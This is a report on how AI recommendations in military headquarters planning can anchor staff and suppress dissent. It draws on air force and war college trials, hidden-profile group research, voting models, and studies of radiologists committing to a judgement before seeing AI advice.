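# Protecting staff dissent when AI recommendations enter military planning

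## How a headquarters plans and where AI recommendations enter

In military planning, a headquarters turns an order from a higher headquarters into orders for its own units. The commander makes the decisions and is responsible for them. The staff are the officers who advise the commander and do most of the work before each decision, including gathering information and preparing options. AI systems now do some of this work. They summarize intelligence, draft candidate plans, estimate losses and rank options. In this report, an "AI recommendation" is any option, ranking, estimate or draft from an AI system that reaches the staff or the commander.

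A staff is useful partly because its members disagree. If the logistics officer thinks the fuel will run out on the second day, the commander needs to know that before choosing a plan. Armed forces, hospitals, airlines and governments have procedures meant to draw out these objections, such as letting the most junior person speak first or appointing an official critic. Most of these procedures are older than the AI systems now in use, and most of the evidence about them comes from settings other than a headquarters that uses AI. The main question here is how well they work in such a headquarters.

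### The staff and the planning steps

Staffs exist because no commander can take in everything a decision depends on. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes how armies divide the work among sections, each responsible for part of the information. The intelligence section follows the enemy, for example, and the logistics section follows fuel and ammunition. Each section keeps a running estimate, a continuously updated assessment of its own field that turns raw information into a judgment the commander can use. For a particular problem, a headquarters usually forms an operational planning team, a temporary group with members from different sections.

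The US Army calls its planning procedure the military decisionmaking process. Other services divide the work differently, but the sequence is similar. The steps below follow the Center for Army Lessons Learned's handbook *Military Decisionmaking Process*, using the example of an invented brigade ordered to seize a bridge.

1. Receipt of mission. The commander and key staff attend a briefing from the higher headquarters and start collecting what they need to plan.
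2. Mission analysis. The staff work out what the order requires, what forces and time they have, what the enemy might do and what they are assuming without proof. In the Marine Corps version, which the Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process* lays out, this step is "problem framing", and it yields a mission statement, the commander's intent and guidance for the options to come.
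3. Course of action development. A course of action is one candidate plan. The brigade's planners might sketch one that crosses the river upstream at night and another that attacks the bridge directly behind artillery fire.
4. Course of action analysis. The staff wargame each plan turn by turn: the brigade acts, someone playing the enemy reacts, the brigade counters.
5. Course of action comparison. The staff weigh the plans against criteria such as speed and risk, and settle on a recommendation.
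6. Course of action approval. The commander accepts a plan, changes it or sends the staff back to work.
7. Orders production. The staff write the order that subordinate units will carry out.

Real staffs are messier than this. King (2018) watched 34 officers lead their staffs through the process at an Army training center in the Mojave Desert, and reported in *Field Grade Tales From a Former OC/T* that most new majors know the steps but are unsure how to make them work. The order of the steps still matters, because each one builds on the conclusions of the one before. If the brigade's mission analysis assumes that the upstream ford is passable, every later comparison depends on that assumption, and an officer who doubts it in step five is asking colleagues to throw away days of work.

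### Where AI output arrives

The best evidence on mission analysis comes from the Marine Corps Command and Staff College, which ran five planning exercises in the 2024–25 academic year. In four of them, a few students had access to a large language model, an AI system that produces text in response to written requests. In *Human-Machine Planning*, Chapa and Cantu (2025), a faculty member and a graduate of the college, used student surveys and the vendor's usage data to see when students used the model. Students used it mostly in the early steps, especially mission analysis, and less afterwards. Those who kept using it reported better answers in the later steps, though Chapa and Cantu suspect that they were simply more persistent users.

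They also found that students used the tool more when working outside their own specialty. An artillery officer assigned to plan sustainment was much more eager to ask it about sustainment than about artillery. In the last and largest exercise, where many students worked in their own fields, they often found its answers redundant. This is a sensible way to use a reference tool, but it means that the output entered at the step that all later planning depends on, through the people least able to notice a mistake in it. The article gives no usage counts, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

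The most cited figures for course of action development come from a 2025 Air Force trial, the third in a series called DASH. The Shadow Operations Center-Nellis hosted it in Las Vegas. Six companies and one in-house team supplied AI tools, and American, Canadian and British operators worked on the same sort of problems as the tools, such as planning a strike or moving aircraft away from a damaged base. According to the Air Force's own account, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, 97 percent of the best tool's options were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of the operators' options. The operators took about 19 minutes, while the tools took less than one.

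The comparison is between the best of several tools and the human operators as a group. The trial's director, Col. John Ohlund, gave further reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The company behind the 97 percent figure had cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the narrative documents so that its software could process them. The operators, most of them trained for air operations, had an hour for problems that also involved space, cyber and naval forces, and the organizers deliberately put them under stress. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare capabilities. Ohlund considered none of the six companies' tools ready for operational use, and noted that writing options is one of 13 steps in his team's model of producing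 an executable plan.

The result still matters. Developers built these tools in a two-week sprint in 2025, so the trial probably understates what a headquarters could have now. The previous trial in the series may matter more for dissent. In that trial, AI tools produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds while human staff produced three in about 16 minutes, but some of the AI's plans would not have worked. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reported that the mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. To catch a mistake like that, an officer has to know sensors and still be checking the AI's plans.

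Planners have also tried AI in wargames. Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* describes an experiment at the Army's Command and General Staff College in which instructors and students used a language model to judge the outcome of each turn. In one turn, a friendly battalion of three companies had to pin down more than five enemy companies. The model's result left the battalion at 75 percent strength and the enemy at 40 percent, which the staff thought was far too optimistic. When they asked for the reasoning, the model's output cited the air support and artillery that the scenario made fully available. The staff had assumed, without saying so, that this support would be weak. They reran the turn with weak support, and the battalion ended at 55 percent strength.

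The participants concluded that the model's logic had been sound. The result may show only that its numbers moved in the right direction when the inputs changed, which does not establish that 75 percent was correct. In the same experiment, a highly detailed prompt kept skewing results toward the friendly side, and people had to correct them repeatedly. A staff would therefore have made mistakes either by always deferring to the model or by rejecting every result that looked odd.

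Two Pentagon programs now give working headquarters similar tools. Agent Network, announced on June 25, 2026, uses AI agents (programs that carry out a chain of tasks with little prompting) to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and give commanders options "within seconds". The Department of War's press release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, stresses targeting and promises that commanders will make every decision. MeriTalk, a trade outlet, reported that the agents will also support operational planning. If the agents send options to the commander that quickly, the staff may not get a chance to object until the commander has already seen an attractive one.

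GenAI.mil is a broader and more mundane tool, a portal to commercial language models that the Pentagon opened in December 2025 and that now includes Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) quotes a senior official who said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million people had used it and that about half a million did so nearly every day. The official also said that the department would extend such models from its unclassified network to its secret and top-secret ones. These figures do not show how much of the use is for planning. But an officer can use a general writing tool at any step of planning, to draft an estimate or a slide, without anyone else on the staff knowing.

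### Forming, expressing and using a judgment

Dissent is disagreement with a favored option, expressed to the people deciding. Private doubts and complaints to a friend after the briefing do not count. Dissent is useful only if the officer forms a judgment and expresses it, and the commander weighs it before deciding. A commander who hears the fuel objection, accepts the risk and attacks anyway has still used the logistics officer's judgment.

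In practice, a procedure can fix one of these without fixing the others. Anonymous comment slips do little to help officers who all read the AI's draft first and never formed a view of their own. Officers who did form a view may still stay silent if the colonel opens the meeting by praising the draft.

Some safeguards mainly help staff form their own judgments. In a human-first order, people commit to their own options before they see the AI's, as in one brigade of the 101st Airborne Division. Labels that mark which parts of a briefing came from an AI, and who checked them, help an officer see what needs closer scrutiny. Other safeguards make it easier to say something unwelcome, such as speaking in reverse order of rank and collecting anonymous written input. Speaking in reverse order also keeps juniors from hearing the senior view before they settle on theirs. Devil's advocates, people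 assigned to argue against the favored option whatever they believe, and red teams, groups whose job is to challenge the plan, raise objections that might not otherwise come up. Multiple advocacy goes further by giving each of several competing options an advocate with real resources. Nonconcurrence, a staff section's formal written refusal to agree to a proposal, records the objection before the decision. The commander may still read it and give it no thought, and no procedure can entirely prevent that.

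### How judgments get lost

Psychologists have names for several of the ways in which this goes wrong.

Anchoring is the tendency for the first answer people see to influence their later judgments. Planners who start from an AI draft of the upstream crossing might spend the afternoon adjusting its timing and never sketch the direct attack. Automation bias is accepting a machine's output instead of checking it oneself, as when a logistics officer copies the AI's fuel estimate into the plan without doing the usual calculation. Conformity is going along with what the group appears to think. For example, an intelligence officer who doubts that the enemy will withdraw might say nothing because four colleagues have just accepted the AI's estimate that it will. Anchoring and automation bias mostly affect how people form a judgment. Conformity can do that too, when people take others' agreement as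 evidence, but often they have already formed a different judgment and don't voice it.

A wargame at the US Army War College on July 18, 2025 seems to show the first two together. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a team that had an AI system on a classified network. The organizers discouraged its use at first, but the team turned to it as soon as the rules allowed. The system's first plan ignored limits on resources but looked reasonable, and the team built on it. Thirty minutes into play, the team realized that the plan could not work, but one member still answered, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. It comes from one team in one game, and no comparison team received the same bad plan from a colleague, so the episode cannot show how much of the trouble arose because the plan came from an AI and how much because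 it was the first plan the team had.

### Whether objecting to a machine is different

That missing comparison matters because, if people treat an AI's plan as they would a colleague's, the older research on dissent should largely still apply. There are reasons to think they might not, but these are hypotheses that have to be tested against the evidence on each procedure.

AI plans can be harder to question because they arrive quickly and look finished. A junior officer's first sketch has visible gaps that prompt questions, whereas an AI system can produce ten complete plans before anyone has read one. If checking a plan takes five minutes, checking ten takes most of an hour, and an officer who asks for that hour holds everyone up. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, argue that such tools also "structure the decision space" before a person enters it, so options that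 nobody generated are never debated. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, expect people to question a system less as it performs well. Neither piece measures the effect it describes, but the 2025 Air Force trial offers a small hint in the same direction. One lieutenant who began as a skeptic came to regard some outputs as "about 80% solutions" and said that this increased her trust.

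When an AI drafts the plan, it is also possible that nobody in the room has reasoned it through. If a colleague proposes the upstream crossing, others can ask what worried her about the bridge, and her reputation depends on the answer. An officer presenting an AI draft may know only what is on the slide. Staff can question the model itself, as the staff did in the wargame experiment, where the exchange exposed a real disagreement about assumptions. But somebody then has to check the model's explanation too, however fluent it is.

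The commander may also have endorsed the recommendation before the staff discuss it. Senior leaders have already endorsed the tools. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) describes an Uncle Sam-style poster in the Pentagon that reads "I want YOU to use AI." Telling people to use a tool is very different from approving a particular plan it produces, but a nervous captain might not rely on that distinction, especially if the commander saw the options first.

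AI recommendations could also make dissent easier. Contradicting a machine embarrasses no one, and an officer who would never call a superior's plan naive might say so of software. The staff in the wargame experiment challenged the model's 75 percent figure on instinct, before they had any argument against it. The Marine students often asked one another questions instead of using the tool, but they were in a classroom, and the tool was new and many of them struggled to use it.

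## What happens to a group's information when everyone consults the same AI

Staff officers often disagree about a plan because they know different things, and each may have good reasons for their view. If they all start from one AI system's answer, some of those differences may disappear before the meeting. How much that matters depends on how accurate the AI is and how well groups use their members' knowledge without it. Evidence suggests that groups use this knowledge poorly.

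### The hidden profile

Psychologists study this problem with a task called a hidden profile, in which members can identify the best option only by pooling facts that each holds alone. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) describes a simple version with three people, seven facts favoring one option and four favoring the other. The table uses the same arrangement for the fictional brigade that has to seize a bridge.

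| Who knows it | Facts for crossing upstream | Facts for attacking the bridge directly |
|---|---|---|
| All three officers | The enemy expects an attack at the bridge | The route is shorter; artillery is already in range; the troops have rehearsed it; units can see and support one another |
| Intelligence officer only | Enemy patrols no longer visit the ford; enemy tanks have moved up behind the bridge | None |
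| Logistics officer only | Artillery ammunition will run low within an hour; fuel trucks can reach the ford unseen | None |
| Engineer only | The river has dropped; the enemy has put explosives under the bridge | None |
| Total each officer can see | 3 | 4 |
| Total the group holds | 7 | 4 |

If all the facts carry equal weight, crossing upstream is the better plan. But each officer sees three reasons for it and four for the direct attack, so all three officers arrive preferring the direct attack and would vote unanimously for the worse plan. Discussion can correct this only if the officers mention the facts that each of them alone knows.

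Groups tend to discuss what everyone already knows more than what only one member knows, a tendency called shared-information bias. A shared fact is more likely to come up because any member who knows it can mention it. People also prefer to mention facts that support the option they already like. And when someone mentions a shared fact, the others can confirm it, which makes it seem more accurate and relevant.

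Stasser and Titus tested this with students who met in groups of four to choose a student body president from three invented candidates. The best candidate had eight good points and the others had four each. In 18 groups, every student read the full descriptions, and 83 percent of these groups chose the best candidate. In the other 38 groups, each student saw only two of the best candidate's eight good points but all of the bad ones. Only 18 percent of these groups chose the best candidate, even though the members of each group together had all the facts and the experimenters had warned them that their information might differ. Discussion did not correct the mistake, and in one version the share of students who preferred the wrong candidate rose from 61 percent beforehand to 75 percent afterwards.

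Later research has repeatedly found the same thing. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch (2009), in *Information Sharing and Team Performance*, combined 72 studies covering about 4,800 groups and found that teams that shared more information performed better. The correlation was 0.42 overall, 0.50 when the measure counted only information that members had held alone, and 0.21 when the studies measured performance by objective results such as profits or simulation scores. Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies in 2012. *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports that they found a correlation of 0.56 between decision quality and how much of its unique information a group brought out. The share of the discussion spent on unique information was more weakly correlated with decision quality, at 0.25. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony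 predicts effective information processing* cites the same meta-analysis as finding that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the profile was hidden than when everyone had all the facts.

Most of these experiments used small groups without ranks, working on a problem built to mislead them. A military staff has some advantages. Its members know which section is responsible for what, and Nicholson and colleagues list clarifying responsibilities among the few interventions that have improved both information exchange and decisions. Officers on a settled staff also know one another, and Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, in *Group composition and decision making*, found that groups containing people who knew each other were better than groups of strangers at identifying a suspect when members held different clues. But a staff consists of specialists, and Mesmer-Magnus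 and DeChurch found that teams shared less information when their members were less alike. A real staff's problem also may not be a hidden profile, and relying on the facts everyone knows does no harm if they already point to the right plan.

### Disagreement before the discussion

Groups do better at hidden profiles if their members start out disagreeing. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) asked students to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. Each student studied part of the information alone and wrote down a preference. The experimenters used these preferences to form 135 groups of three.

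| Before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All three preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, and all were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and one was right | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Everyone had all the facts | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Groups did better when their members disagreed, even if all of them were wrong. Having one member who was right also helped, as expected. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes and brought up 71 percent of the available information, compared with 15 minutes and 54 percent for the others. In one of the unanimous groups, the members told each other their preferences, saw that they agreed and finished without mentioning any facts about the candidates.

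The least certain finding is that disagreement helps even when everyone in the group is wrong. The difference between 7 and 26 percent only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.044), and Stasser and Titus had looked for a similar effect in 1985 without finding one. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues argue that Stasser and Titus tried to create disagreement indirectly, through the facts they gave participants, and often failed. In their own experiment, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues could not randomly assign which students would prefer the best candidate, so the 62 percent may partly reflect sharper students. The students also really disagreed, so the experiment is weaker evidence for procedures that assign someone to object.

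If every officer reads an AI's recommendation before forming a view, and most find it convincing, the staff starts the meeting in the same position as the groups in the table's first row. If the recommendation is wrong, the officers have little reason to bring up the facts that would show the error.

### Sharing more facts may not be enough

A staff could instead use AI to run the discussion, without asking it for a recommendation. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Bringing Everyone to the Table* with 1,475 people in 281 online groups. Each group had ten minutes to choose one of three invented cities to host a sporting event. Taken together, the facts favored Eldoron, but each member's own briefing favored Myloria. Groups had either no facilitator, a single message asking them to share what they knew, a human facilitator, or GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released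 in 2024, as facilitator. The model had no facts about the cities. It sent a message every 90 seconds, often asking a quiet member by name to contribute.

Groups with the AI facilitator brought up an average of 2.9 more of the 30 possible facts than groups without a facilitator. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61 percent of the AI-facilitated groups, compared with 39 percent of the unfacilitated ones. But only 23 percent of the AI-facilitated groups chose Eldoron, compared with 31 percent of the unfacilitated groups. That difference could easily be due to chance. With about 70 groups in each condition, the experiment was too small to rule out either a small benefit or a fairly large harm.

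Alsobay and colleagues also worked out what each group would have chosen by simply adding up the good and bad facts its members mentioned. By that measure, 63 percent of the AI-facilitated groups should have picked Eldoron, but many of those groups still chose the wrong city.

Earlier experiments suggest why. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people partial information about job candidates, then the record of an invented discussion that contained every fact. Hardly anyone who started with a misleading set of facts found the best candidate. People judged facts that supported their first preference to be better evidence than facts that contradicted it. They need not have wished to deceive themselves, since people examine a fact more closely when it clashes with what they already believe, and so find more flaws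 in it. In *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010) estimated that almost half of groups would still fail for this reason even if they exchanged every relevant fact.

Whether a group shares facts or preferences first can also affect its decision. Nicholson and colleagues describe an experiment by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010) in which some groups had to exchange facts before saying which option they preferred. Forty percent of these groups solved the hidden profile, compared with 7 percent of the groups that announced their preferences first. Groups can share facts first and still benefit from disagreement, since people can hold different views without revealing them right away.

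An AI recommendation is in effect an announced preference, and often the first one a staff hears. None of the experiments on announced preferences used an AI, so officers might discount an AI's preference more than a colleague's, or less if the AI has a record of being right. The evidence also suggests that officers who are asked to commit to their own options early, when they have only partial facts, may then defend those options against better ones.

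### When everyone makes the same mistake

Even a group that shares its facts perfectly can go wrong if its members all make the same error. Suppose nine officers each estimate how many days a brigade's fuel will last, and the commander takes the average. Averaging works because some officers guess too high and others too low, so it works less well if they all relied on the same AI estimate.

A standard formula shows how much less. Let *r* be the correlation between any two officers' errors. It is 0 if one officer's error gives no clue to another's, and 1 if their errors always move together exactly. If each estimate has an error variance of *v*, the average of *n* estimates has an error variance of *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. With *m* independent estimates, it would be *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the group is worth:

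*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Nine officers with *r* = 0.5 are worth 9/5, or 1.8, independent officers, and at that correlation no number of officers is worth more than two independent ones. If *r* is 0.1, the same nine are worth five. The formula assumes that all the officers are equally accurate, that every pair has the same correlation and that the commander takes a plain average. It also leaves out constant bias. If the AI always overestimates by a day and everyone copies it, the average will be a day too high however many people there are. The value of 0.5 is an illustration, and a staff could estimate its own by comparing officers' past estimates with what happened.

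Recent research gives some reason to expect high correlations. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which using one model for many decisions produced correlated errors, and in which ChatGPT made individual stories more creative but made the stories as a group less varied. In *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025), a generic AI agent made much less distinctive choices for people than they made for themselves, though the size of the effect depended on the agent's design. This is indirect evidence about military estimates, because similar answers are a problem only when they are wrong in similar ways, and stories and personal tastes have no right answer.

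Consulting several AI systems may help less than expected. *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (2026) compared groups of human scientists with groups of AI models. The human groups gained more from combining their answers, even when the groups were the same size, because their members differed more. The models may have been more alike because they learned from much the same material. For one kind of prediction, in which individual AIs were only slightly better than individual humans, combining answers sometimes put the humans ahead. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) found that people advised by a small panel of AIs made more accurate decisions than people advised by one, but that enlarging the panel brought no further benefit.

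### Should the staff just follow the AI?

Even if the AI is better than any one of the officers, whether they should follow it depends on how its errors and theirs are related.

Suppose five officers and an AI have to choose between two plans. Exactly one plan is right, and there is no reason in advance to favor either. Each officer is right 70 percent of the time, and the AI is right 80 percent of the time. Their errors are independent, and everyone knows these accuracy rates.

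| How the group decides | Chance of choosing the right plan |
|---|---|
| One officer decides alone | 70% |
| Everyone follows the AI | 80% |
| Majority of the five officers, without the AI | 84% |
| All six judgments, weighted by accuracy | 88% |

The 84 percent is the chance that at least three of the five officers are right. The last row weights each judgment by its log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The weight is 0.85 for an officer and 1.39 for the AI, so the AI counts for about 1.6 officers. It can overturn a three-to-two majority of the officers, but four officers outvote it even if the fifth agrees with it.

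When the AI is right, the group therefore needs at least two officers to agree with it, which happens 96.9 percent of the time. When the AI is wrong, the group needs at least four officers to be right, which happens 52.8 percent of the time. The group's overall chance of being right is 0.8 × 0.969 + 0.2 × 0.528, or about 88 percent. A commander can apply this by following the AI unless at least four of the five officers disagree. This works only if the commander knows what the officers thought before they saw the AI's answer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports the same general result, that combining human and AI judgments independently increases accuracy.

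Now suppose the officers see the AI's answer first. Each adopts it half the time, at random, and otherwise sticks to an independent judgment. Each officer is then right 75 percent of the time, up from 70, but the majority is right about 83 percent of the time, slightly less than before. If the officers always adopt the AI's answer, each of them is right 80 percent of the time, and so is the majority. In both cases, the group becomes less accurate even though each officer becomes more accurate. The group loses knowledge that individual officers had and the AI lacked, because an officer who adopts a wrong answer usually keeps quiet about the reason to doubt it.

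This can happen even if everyone behaves sensibly. Suppose the officers speak in turn, and each wants to give the answer most likely to be right. The first officer privately disagrees with the AI but knows that it is right more often than she is, so she goes along with it. The second officer realizes that she would have agreed with the AI whatever she thought, so he learns nothing from her answer. He is in the same position she was in, so he goes along too, as do the other three. Economists call this an information cascade. People rationally ignore their own information because of what came before, so others learn nothing from their agreement.

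The group is still right only 80 percent of the time, although the agreement of five officers and an AI looks like strong evidence to the commander. In about one decision in six (0.2 × 0.84), the AI is wrong and most of the officers privately have the right answer, but nobody says so. This happens even though no one in the example is afraid of the commander. Changing the speaking order would not help, because everyone has already seen the AI's answer.

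The case for independence gets weaker as the AI improves. If the AI is right 90 percent of the time, it is right more often than the officers' majority, and weighing all six judgments raises accuracy only to 92.5 percent. At 95 percent, weighing them adds 0.6 points. Above about 98.6 percent, even five officers who all disagreed with the AI should not change the decision. The 2025 Air Force trial measured how well tools and operators drafted options, which is a different task from choosing between two plausible plans. If the gap between the best tool and the operators were the same for that choice, the officers' votes would add nothing.

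It also gets weaker if the officers make the same mistakes. Suppose half the time they all reason from the same doctrine or the same bad map, so they are all right or all wrong together. Each is still right 70 percent of the time, but their majority is now right only 77 percent of the time. Weighing all six judgments as before gives 79 percent, slightly worse than following the AI alone. In this example, the commander should also trust four officers who disagree with the AI more than five who do, because the one officer who sides with the AI shows that the five were not all repeating the same reasoning.

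The hardest assumption to meet is that everyone knows the accuracy rates. A headquarters makes few decisions that anyone can later score as right or wrong, and it never finds out how the rejected plan would have gone. An AI could be right 95 percent of the time in exercises and much less often against an enemy who behaves in new ways. Officers' independent judgments are worth more when nobody is sure how good the AI is, because disagreement is one of the few early signs that it may be failing.

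Voting also cannot solve a hidden profile, however carefully someone weighs the votes. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives the example of three people judging a suspect. They all know the same two incriminating facts, and each also knows a different fact that points to innocence. All three would vote guilty, but together they have three facts for innocence and two for guilt. Independent votes protect against copied errors, but the group still has to talk to find out what only one person knows.

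### If the AI holds every section's data

An AI system might get around the hidden profile by reading everything, and the Pentagon's Agent Network is a step in that direction. If the patrol reports, ammunition figures and river measurements are all in the data, the AI can put the seven facts for crossing upstream next to the four for the direct attack before the officers meet. It would also help with forgetting. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, by Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, lists information overload and biased recall among the reasons groups fail at these tasks, and a database doesn't get overloaded or misremember the way a tired officer does.

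Consulting the same AI could help a group a great deal with facts that someone has written down. In Schulz-Hardt and colleagues' research, all 19 groups that began with complete information chose the best candidate, but their members got every fact before they formed a preference. An AI summary that arrives after the officers have settled on a plan is closer to the experiments in which people read everything and still stuck to their first choice. A recommendation without the underlying facts gives the officers nothing to check against what they know.

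Much of what a staff knows is not in any system. The logistics officer may know that one battalion commander always reports vehicles as ready when half of them need repairs. The AI would have the report but nothing to indicate that it is wrong. A liaison officer may have gathered over dinner that an ally will not send troops across the river, whatever the agreement says. An engineer who walked the bank yesterday may have a bad feeling about the mud but no measurement to support it. Other information may be only on a network the AI cannot reach, or may be an hour old and not yet entered.

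Facts that no one wrote down could become harder to bring up. Once every officer has read the AI's summary, everything in it is shared information, which leaves a smaller hidden profile made up only of those unwritten facts. If the usual bias toward shared information applies, the meeting will mostly be about the summary. The officers may also confirm its contents to one another. If three sections' slides list the ford as passable, that looks like three sources, even if all three took it from the same AI output.

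No experiment described here tested this directly, but one would not be difficult to run. Researchers could give groups a complete and accurate AI summary of the written facts, tell one member of each group a few decisive facts that are not written down, and count how often those facts come up. In the meantime, a chief of staff could hold back the AI's answer until each section has said what it knows that is missing from the system.

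## Making people draft their own options before they see the AI's

Holding back the AI's answer until the staff sections have given their views is a mild form of the human-first order. In the strict form, people write down their own options or judgments before seeing the AI's answer, and nobody can quietly edit what they wrote afterwards. This protects independent judgment, the view a person forms before learning what the AI recommends or what the commander or colleagues think.

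Research on groups suggests that this protection has to be in place before staff see the AI's options. *The anchoring-bias in groups* (de Wilde, Ten Velden and de Dreu, 2018) reports three experiments in which cooperative groups making numerical decisions were open to anchoring. The anchor shifted members' initial preferences, and there was no sign that it worked by distorting what they told one another. If staffs behave the same way, even a good discussion comes too late to prevent anchoring once everyone has read the AI's estimate. Anchoring was weaker in groups that had to account for how they reached their decision, and in groups with competitive motives.

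*Are groups 'less behavioral'?* (2017) reports that groups resisted anchors better than individuals on factual questions, but were just as biased when they estimated probabilities or prices. Discussion may therefore help staff resist an AI's figure for how much fuel a tank company burns in a day, but it may not undo the effect of an AI's estimate of how likely the enemy is to withdraw from the bridge.

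### The steps

A full version for the fictional brigade that has to seize a bridge would have five steps.

1. Draft and commit. Each planner or small team gets the same order, maps and reports and drafts an option alone. They file it with the time, their main reasons and how confident they are.
2. Run the AI separately. Someone outside the drafting teams gives the AI the same documents and a neutral question. The AI has no access to the drafts.
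3. Reveal both sets together. The staff see the human and AI options side by side.
4. Explain the differences. If the AI's output favors the upstream crossing and the engineer proposed attacking the bridge, she says what she knows that the AI's data may lack. Someone else checks the AI's stated reasons against the documents.
5. Log the changes. Anyone who changes an option records what changed and why, and the original stays on file.

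Experimenters use a shorter version called the judge-advisor system. In *More Isn't Always Better*, for example, participants made a prediction and rated their confidence from one to seven. They then read the AI's prediction and explanation, made a final prediction and rated their confidence again. Comparing the two answers shows how far the advice moved each person. A headquarters gets the same information if it keeps staff estimates from before and after they see the AI's. If the intelligence officer puts the chance of an enemy withdrawal at 40 percent before reading the AI's estimate and 70 percent afterward, the commander can ask what persuaded him.

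Few staffs would have time for the full version at every planning step, but people can commit to something smaller than a finished plan. The times in this table are illustrative.

| What people commit to | Example | Time | What it leaves unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full course of action | The upstream crossing, with its timeline, artillery support and supply plan | Several hours | Very little, but the team may become attached to it |
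| A sketch | An arrow on the map and five lines on the main effort, the biggest risk and the reserve | 20 to 30 minutes | Details such as timing and fuel |
| A written estimate | "60 percent likely that the ford is passable on Thursday" | A few minutes | Anything the question left out |

Time is tight because army headquarters try to use no more than a third of the time available and leave the rest to the units below them. With 72 hours before an attack, the brigade has 24 hours to produce its order, and three hours of separate drafting would take an eighth of that. Much of this work isn't extra, since someone has to develop options anyway and the AI can run in the meantime. The extra work comes from having several teams draft options for the same problem and then comparing the results. For most decisions, a sketch is probably the best trade-off between time and benefit. It records the basic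 choice between crossing upstream and attacking the bridge, which staff are most likely to accept by default when they see a polished AI plan.

### What people do after they commit

Most of the direct evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can check a diagnosis against a known answer. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test with working experts, in which 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's answers along with the image, and the other eight recorded their own answers first. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for the second group.

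On findings that radiologists usually agree about, those who committed to an answer before seeing the AI's were somewhat more accurate than the others when the AI was wrong (66 percent against 62) and slightly less accurate when it was right (94 against 96). Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. But those who committed first revised only about 5 percent of the answers that conflicted with the AI's.

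Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, found a milder form of this reluctance among eight radiologists who looked for prostate cancer in 75 MRI scans. The AI contradicted a radiologist's first diagnosis on about 23 scans, and the radiologist switched on roughly one in five of these. Average accuracy rose from 63 to 66 percent, while the AI alone scored 69 percent. When radiologists kept a diagnosis the AI contradicted, they were right about 44 percent of the time, so they would have done slightly better by always switching.

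At least a month later, the same radiologists read 100 scans, including 50 from the first round, with the AI's answer visible from the start. On the repeated scans, they scored 65.7 percent when they committed to an answer first and 64.7 percent when they saw the AI's answer first, which is no real difference. The median time per scan fell from 145 seconds to 116. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the order, because the second round also began by showing each radiologist how they and the AI had scored in the first round.

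Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues deliberately planted bad advice, which neither of the experiments above did. Their study, *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, was published in *European Radiology* in 2026. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, first without AI and later with it. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the researchers secretly moved 30 percent of the AI's recommendations by one category on a scale of how suspicious an image looks. When the altered advice came first, radiologists followed it in 36.1 percent of cases. When they had already made their own reading, they abandoned a correct reading for the wrong advice in 33.9 percent of cases.

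On these figures, committing first gave almost no protection. The two rates don't measure quite the same thing, since a radiologist who followed bad advice from the start might have made the same mistake without it. The study also had only six readers, and its AI was wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the stubbornness in the other two experiments. One possible reason is that accepting the wrong advice took a smaller change for mammogram readers, who could move one category, than for MRI readers, who had to go from "no cancer" to "cancer". If so, a planner who has committed to the upstream crossing may keep it but accept the AI's changes to its start time or fuel requirement without much thought.

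Explanations helped more than the order did. In a further round, the AI's advice came with a heatmap of the parts of the image that had most influenced it, and both rates fell to about 17 or 18 percent. Practice may explain some of that drop if the heatmap round always came last. Even so, the result supports taking the fourth step of the procedure seriously and asking for reasons that an officer can check against the map. Pesapane and colleagues also recommend that radiologists record their impression before they see the AI's. Without that record, nobody can tell later whether a mistake was the radiologist's own or came from the AI.

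### The trial with 70 physicians

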